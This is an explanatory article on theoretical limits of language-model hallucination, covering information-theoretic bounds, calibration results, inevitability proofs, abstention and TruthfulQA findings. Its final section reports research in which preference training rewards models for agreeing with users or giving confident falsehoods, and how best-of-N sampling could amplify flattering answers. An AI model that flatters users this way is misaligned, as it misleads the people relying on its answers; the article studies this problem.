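A better detector could block more of a model's wrong answers, but on some questions the model has no right answer to put in their place. Theoretical results help identify these questions. One theorem limits every procedure that works from a fixed model alone. Other results limit only models that still imitate their training text, and some of the best-known claims that hallucination is inevitable have little bearing on ordinary factual questions.

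### Information about the truth cannot grow

Zhao and colleagues prove their theorem for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has $m$ possible answers. The correct one, $A$, is equally likely to be any of them and is independent of the answers to other questions.

A selection method may query the model any number of times and base each query on the earlier replies. It may also read the probabilities of tokens or of whole answers. It then turns the transcript $T$ of these exchanges into an output $R$. This description covers temperature, voting and long reasoning, but excludes search and any other outside source.

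The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(A;R) = H(A) - H(A\mid R)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain we are about it at the start, and $H(A\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the output. The theorem is

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;\text{model})$$

To prove it, Zhao and colleagues follow the transcript step by step. The method chooses each query based on the transcript so far, and the model draws each reply from its fixed probabilities, so both steps depend on the true answer $A$ only through the model. Someone who already had the whole model would therefore learn nothing more about $A$ from the transcript, and the output depends only on the transcript. The true answer, the model, the transcript and the output form a chain, and by a standard result called the data-processing inequality, information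 about $A$ cannot increase along such a chain.

### What this means for accuracy

Fano's inequality turns this limit into a limit on accuracy. Let $P_e$ be the chance that the output is not the correct answer, so that an abstention counts as an error here. Suppose we see the output and want to work out $A$. We first ask whether the output is correct, a yes-or-no question with an entropy of at most $\log 2$. If it is correct, we know $A$. If it isn't, at most $m$ candidates remain, with an entropy of at most $\log m$. Therefore

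$$H(A\mid R) \le \log 2 + P_e \log m$$

Since all $m$ answers are equally likely at the start, $H(A) = \log m$. Combining this with the theorem gives

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\text{model}) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday, $m$ is 365 and $\log m$ is 5.90. If the model has stored nothing about the date, the error rate is at least 1 − 0.69/5.90, or 88%, however many samples the method draws. The true rate is higher, 364/365, because a blind guess is right only once in 365 attempts. The bound is lower than this because the derivation rounds the entropy of the yes-or-no question up to $\log 2$. If the method must name a date, we can use the exact entropy and count only the 364 other dates, and the inequality then gives exactly the true rate.

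The simple bound is weaker when there are few candidates. For a yes-or-no question, it allows an error rate of zero, although a guess would be wrong half the time. The bound also changes if some answers are more likely than others, since a method can then do well by naming the most common one.

With abstentions counted separately, the hallucination rate is at least the share of questions answered minus the same fraction:

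$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{answer rate} - \frac{I(A;\text{model}) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

A model with no stored birthdays that answers half of the questions therefore gets at least 38% of all the questions wrong. How often a model will answer has to be measured in experiments, because the theorem does not predict it. In some experiments, longer reasoning mainly changed how often models abstained.

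None of this applies to a fact that the model has stored but fails to produce. Many questions also need both recall and reasoning, and extra computation can help with the reasoning even when it cannot supply a missing fact. Zhao and colleagues do not measure $I(A;\text{model})$ for any real model, so their theorem explains why gains level off but does not predict the accuracy at which they do.

### Adding information or rearranging it

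A method that can consult an outside source is limited by the information in the model and the source combined, which can be much more than the model has alone. This fits the finding that more computation helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool.

The theorem suggests a division between procedures that bring in new information and those that only rearrange what the model already has. This division cuts across the one between training and inference. This interpretation goes beyond Zhao and colleagues, who apply the theorem only to methods that leave the model fixed.

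| | At inference | Through training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds information | Search, a supplied document, a larger model as monitor, a probe trained on labeled answers | Training on new text, rewards based on reference answers |
| Rearranges it | Temperature, DoLa, majority voting, longer reasoning without tools | Tuning on the model's own most consistent answers |

The probe is the hardest case to classify. Its labels concern other questions, and under the theorem's assumptions the answers to other questions give no information about this one. But labels can still show us how to read the model. Suppose one value inside the model is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, or the reverse, depending on chance during training. Without labels, we can't use the value to tell whether a new statement is true. With one labeled statement, we can work out which number means "true" and then read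 off the truth of all the others.

Labels of this kind can only help retrieve facts that a model has already stored. For example, the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained recognized even some correct answers that the models never produced.

By contrast, if a model is tuned on its own confidence and the training signal comes only from its samples, tuning adds another link to the chain, so the tuned model can contain no more information about the truth than the original. Yet when Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-2 without reference documents, its biographies became much more accurate. The theorem allows this because the model can choose what to include in a biography.

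Their experiment is not a pure test, because Llama-1 supplied the answers used to score Llama-2's claims and GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. It still shows that rearranging information can remove many false statements, in this case more than some methods that add information.

### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Another limit on base models comes from the goal of predicting text well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives it for an idealized model that writes without a prompt and learns from error-free documents, each with at most one fact.

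They start by estimating how many facts the training data miss. If we remove one randomly chosen fact from the data, it will be absent from what remains only if it appeared exactly once. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact we see will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text from the same source will be new to the model.

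A calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the right dates from the wrong ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

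$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, $w$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays with $s$ = 0.2, $w$ = 364, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. With a million examples, the third term is much larger and the bound falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for 100 million examples.

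The 2024 version would give no useful figure for birthdays. One of its correction terms is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that ratio is 1/364, so the term is about 82%, which is larger than the 20% it corrects.

$\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all answers it assigns a probability above $1/w$ and the total probability of those same answers in the training distribution. If the totals differ, multiplying the model's probabilities for these answers by a suitable constant, and rescaling the rest, would improve its predictions. Ordinary training on text therefore tends to make $\delta$ small.

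The result applies only to facts that a model cannot work out. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic or to invent the titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places. When models do invent titles, there must be other causes, such as limited capacity.

### Escaping the limit by saying less

Kalai and Vempala note that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because it applies only to calibrated models. If a system replies "I don't know" about every birthday it has not seen, it no longer gives 20% of its probability to unseen dates. Then $\delta$ is about 0.2, which cancels $s$ and leaves a bound of about zero. Kalai and colleagues give the simpler example of a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never makes an error, but it can answer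 very few questions.

Breaking calibration does not itself prevent errors. Greedy decoding also breaks calibration, because it puts all the probability on one answer, but when the question asks for a birthday that wasn't in the training data, that answer is still wrong 364 times out of 365.

Das and Srivastava (2026) make this point more generally in *Innovation*. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. In their setting, the true statements are those that can occur in the source of the training text, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. An innovative model then almost certainly gives some probability to false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

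Let $u$ be the probability that a model gives to unseen statements, and let $\rho$ be the largest possible number of true statements divided by the number of unseen ones. With a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge u\left(1-\frac{\rho}{\eta}\right)$$

If $u$ is 10% and $\rho$ is 0.001, the hallucination rate is at least 9.8% with 95% probability. Only a model that never produces a new statement avoids hallucination completely.

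This conclusion assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can state a correct sum it has never seen, but the framework treats that sum as no more likely to be true than an incorrect one. Das and Srivastava tested the relation on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' output that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about false facts.

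Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study what models that do generalize must give up to avoid false output. Their model is given random examples of valid statements and a possibly infinite list of candidate sets, one of which is the full set of valid statements. They ask whether the model can learn to produce only valid statements while also having breadth, meaning that it can produce all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that a model can always learn to avoid invalid statements if it may give up breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists of candidates, a large class of models that includes next-token predictors cannot both avoid invalid statements and have breadth.

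Suppose a model is given 4, 8, 12 and 16 as examples of valid numbers. The valid numbers may be the multiples of four or all the even numbers. Sticking to multiples of four is safe but may leave out half of the valid numbers, while adding 6 risks an error. With only these two candidates, the model could stick to multiples of four until it was shown another even number, such as 6, but for many infinite lists of candidates, no such strategy works.

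The result changes when the model also receives examples marked as invalid. Learning that 6 is invalid immediately rules out every candidate that includes 6. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such examples, a model can achieve both goals for any list whose candidates can be numbered one after another. They suggest that feedback after the main training can serve the same purpose, which would also add information.

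It is less clear how much breadth a model can gain by tolerating some errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of breadth and permitted error rate, there is a problem that a model can solve at that combination but not at any stricter one. The paper leaves open when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

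Some theorems seem to go further and rule out any model that never hallucinates. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove the best-known one by diagonalization, a method that Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the models in a given class, including every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1 and so on.
2. List all possible questions in the same way.
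3. Define the correct answer to question $i$ as something other than the answer that model $i$ gives.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question $i$ must differ from the answers of all models up to model $i$, then every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof fixes the models first and then defines the truth. It shows that, for any such list of models, all of them fail on some possible set of correct answers, but it does not show that the facts of our world form such a set. It also allows only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction and acknowledges that it requires a truth defined outside the list of models.

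Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance, because infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that training data that is good and plentiful enough can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like. Their result does not help a model answer a question about a birthday that is missing from the data.

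Allowing abstention changes the conclusion again. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that answers yes-or-no questions and may also abstain. It can avoid every error by always abstaining, so the limit is on how many questions it can answer. In a formal theory of arithmetic, for example, we can prove some statements, refute others and do neither for the rest. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A program that always stops and never gives a false answer must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted.

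A program with unlimited time could answer all of these by searching through proofs until it found one, but it would never stop on the statements that have neither a proof nor a refutation. This limit matters for mathematics and for questions about what programs do, but not for a fixed list of historical facts, which a program can look up.

### Falsehoods that the model has learned

Better imitation of the training data should make imitative falsehoods, such as the one about smashed mirrors, more common. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models did give fewer true answers to TruthfulQA's questions:

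| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Larger models scored lower on truthfulness partly because small models gave more empty answers, which count as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall from the smallest model to the largest. But larger models also did worse on multiple-choice questions, where an empty answer is impossible, so empty answers cannot be the whole explanation.

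The researchers had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model. Yet GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models not used in the filtering, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This suggests that the misconceptions, not the form of the questions, caused the trouble.

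The trend did not hold for several later models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher, whose largest versions improved with size again. Progress from size alone was slow. By simple extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 95% for a human. An early Anthropic model improved with size only after it was trained to answer as if prompted to be honest and helpful. In Sun's later tests, Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding gave answers that were both true and informative to 76% of the questions. The best setup in the 2021 paper reached 24%, although different graders judged the two sets of answers.

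Methods that favor a model's most probable answer make a falsehood more likely if the model has learned to prefer it to the truth. Suppose a model gives a misconception a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the misconception's probability to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. Under majority voting, the misconception wins 68% of the time with five sampled answers, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

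Zhao and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a correction here, because the model contains the truth, but nothing leads it to give the truth rather than the more common claim. A prompt can help a little. The prompt that encouraged care nearly tripled the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers, but it raised the share that were both true and informative only from 18% to 21%, so it mostly made the model noncommittal. Human feedback can help more, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that further training of the base model reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

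### Facts that change after training

A correct answer can become false while the model stays the same. The LLaMA model that said Argentina had won two World Cups was right until December 2022. Sampling such a model again is likely to produce the same outdated answer, so a vote would select it and its low semantic entropy would make it look reliable. The model may still have indirect clues that an answer is outdated, such as the date a president's term was due to end, and could use them to abstain.

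The theoretical results mostly don't address changing facts. Kalai and Vempala assume an unchanging world, and Suzuki and colleagues ignore changes in what counts as an acceptable answer. The best evidence that a decoding rule can help comes from context-aware decoding, which made models follow a supplied document more often when the document contradicted what they had learned in training. The document provides the new fact, and the decoding rule only makes the model more likely to use it.

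### Disputed answers and answers that please

For some questions, people disagree about what is true. Lin and colleagues count only literal truth, so they mark a claim as false if it is true only within a belief system, such as astrology. Even so, an outside researcher who checked 100 of their questions disagreed with 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. On a disputed question, a vote returns the view the model expresses most often and hides the disagreement. Changing the temperature does not solve this either. In tests by Pan and colleagues, it barely affected how often models reported every documented answer.

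Training can also reward a model for agreeing with the user. Imamura cites research in which human preference data sometimes favored agreeable or well-written answers over true ones, and experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance. A reward model trained on such preferences could bring the same bias to best-of-N sampling, where drawing more samples would give it more flattering answers to choose from.

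Truth probes can detect such answers, but in the tests by Ying and colleagues, the probes did well only when their training data included similar cases.
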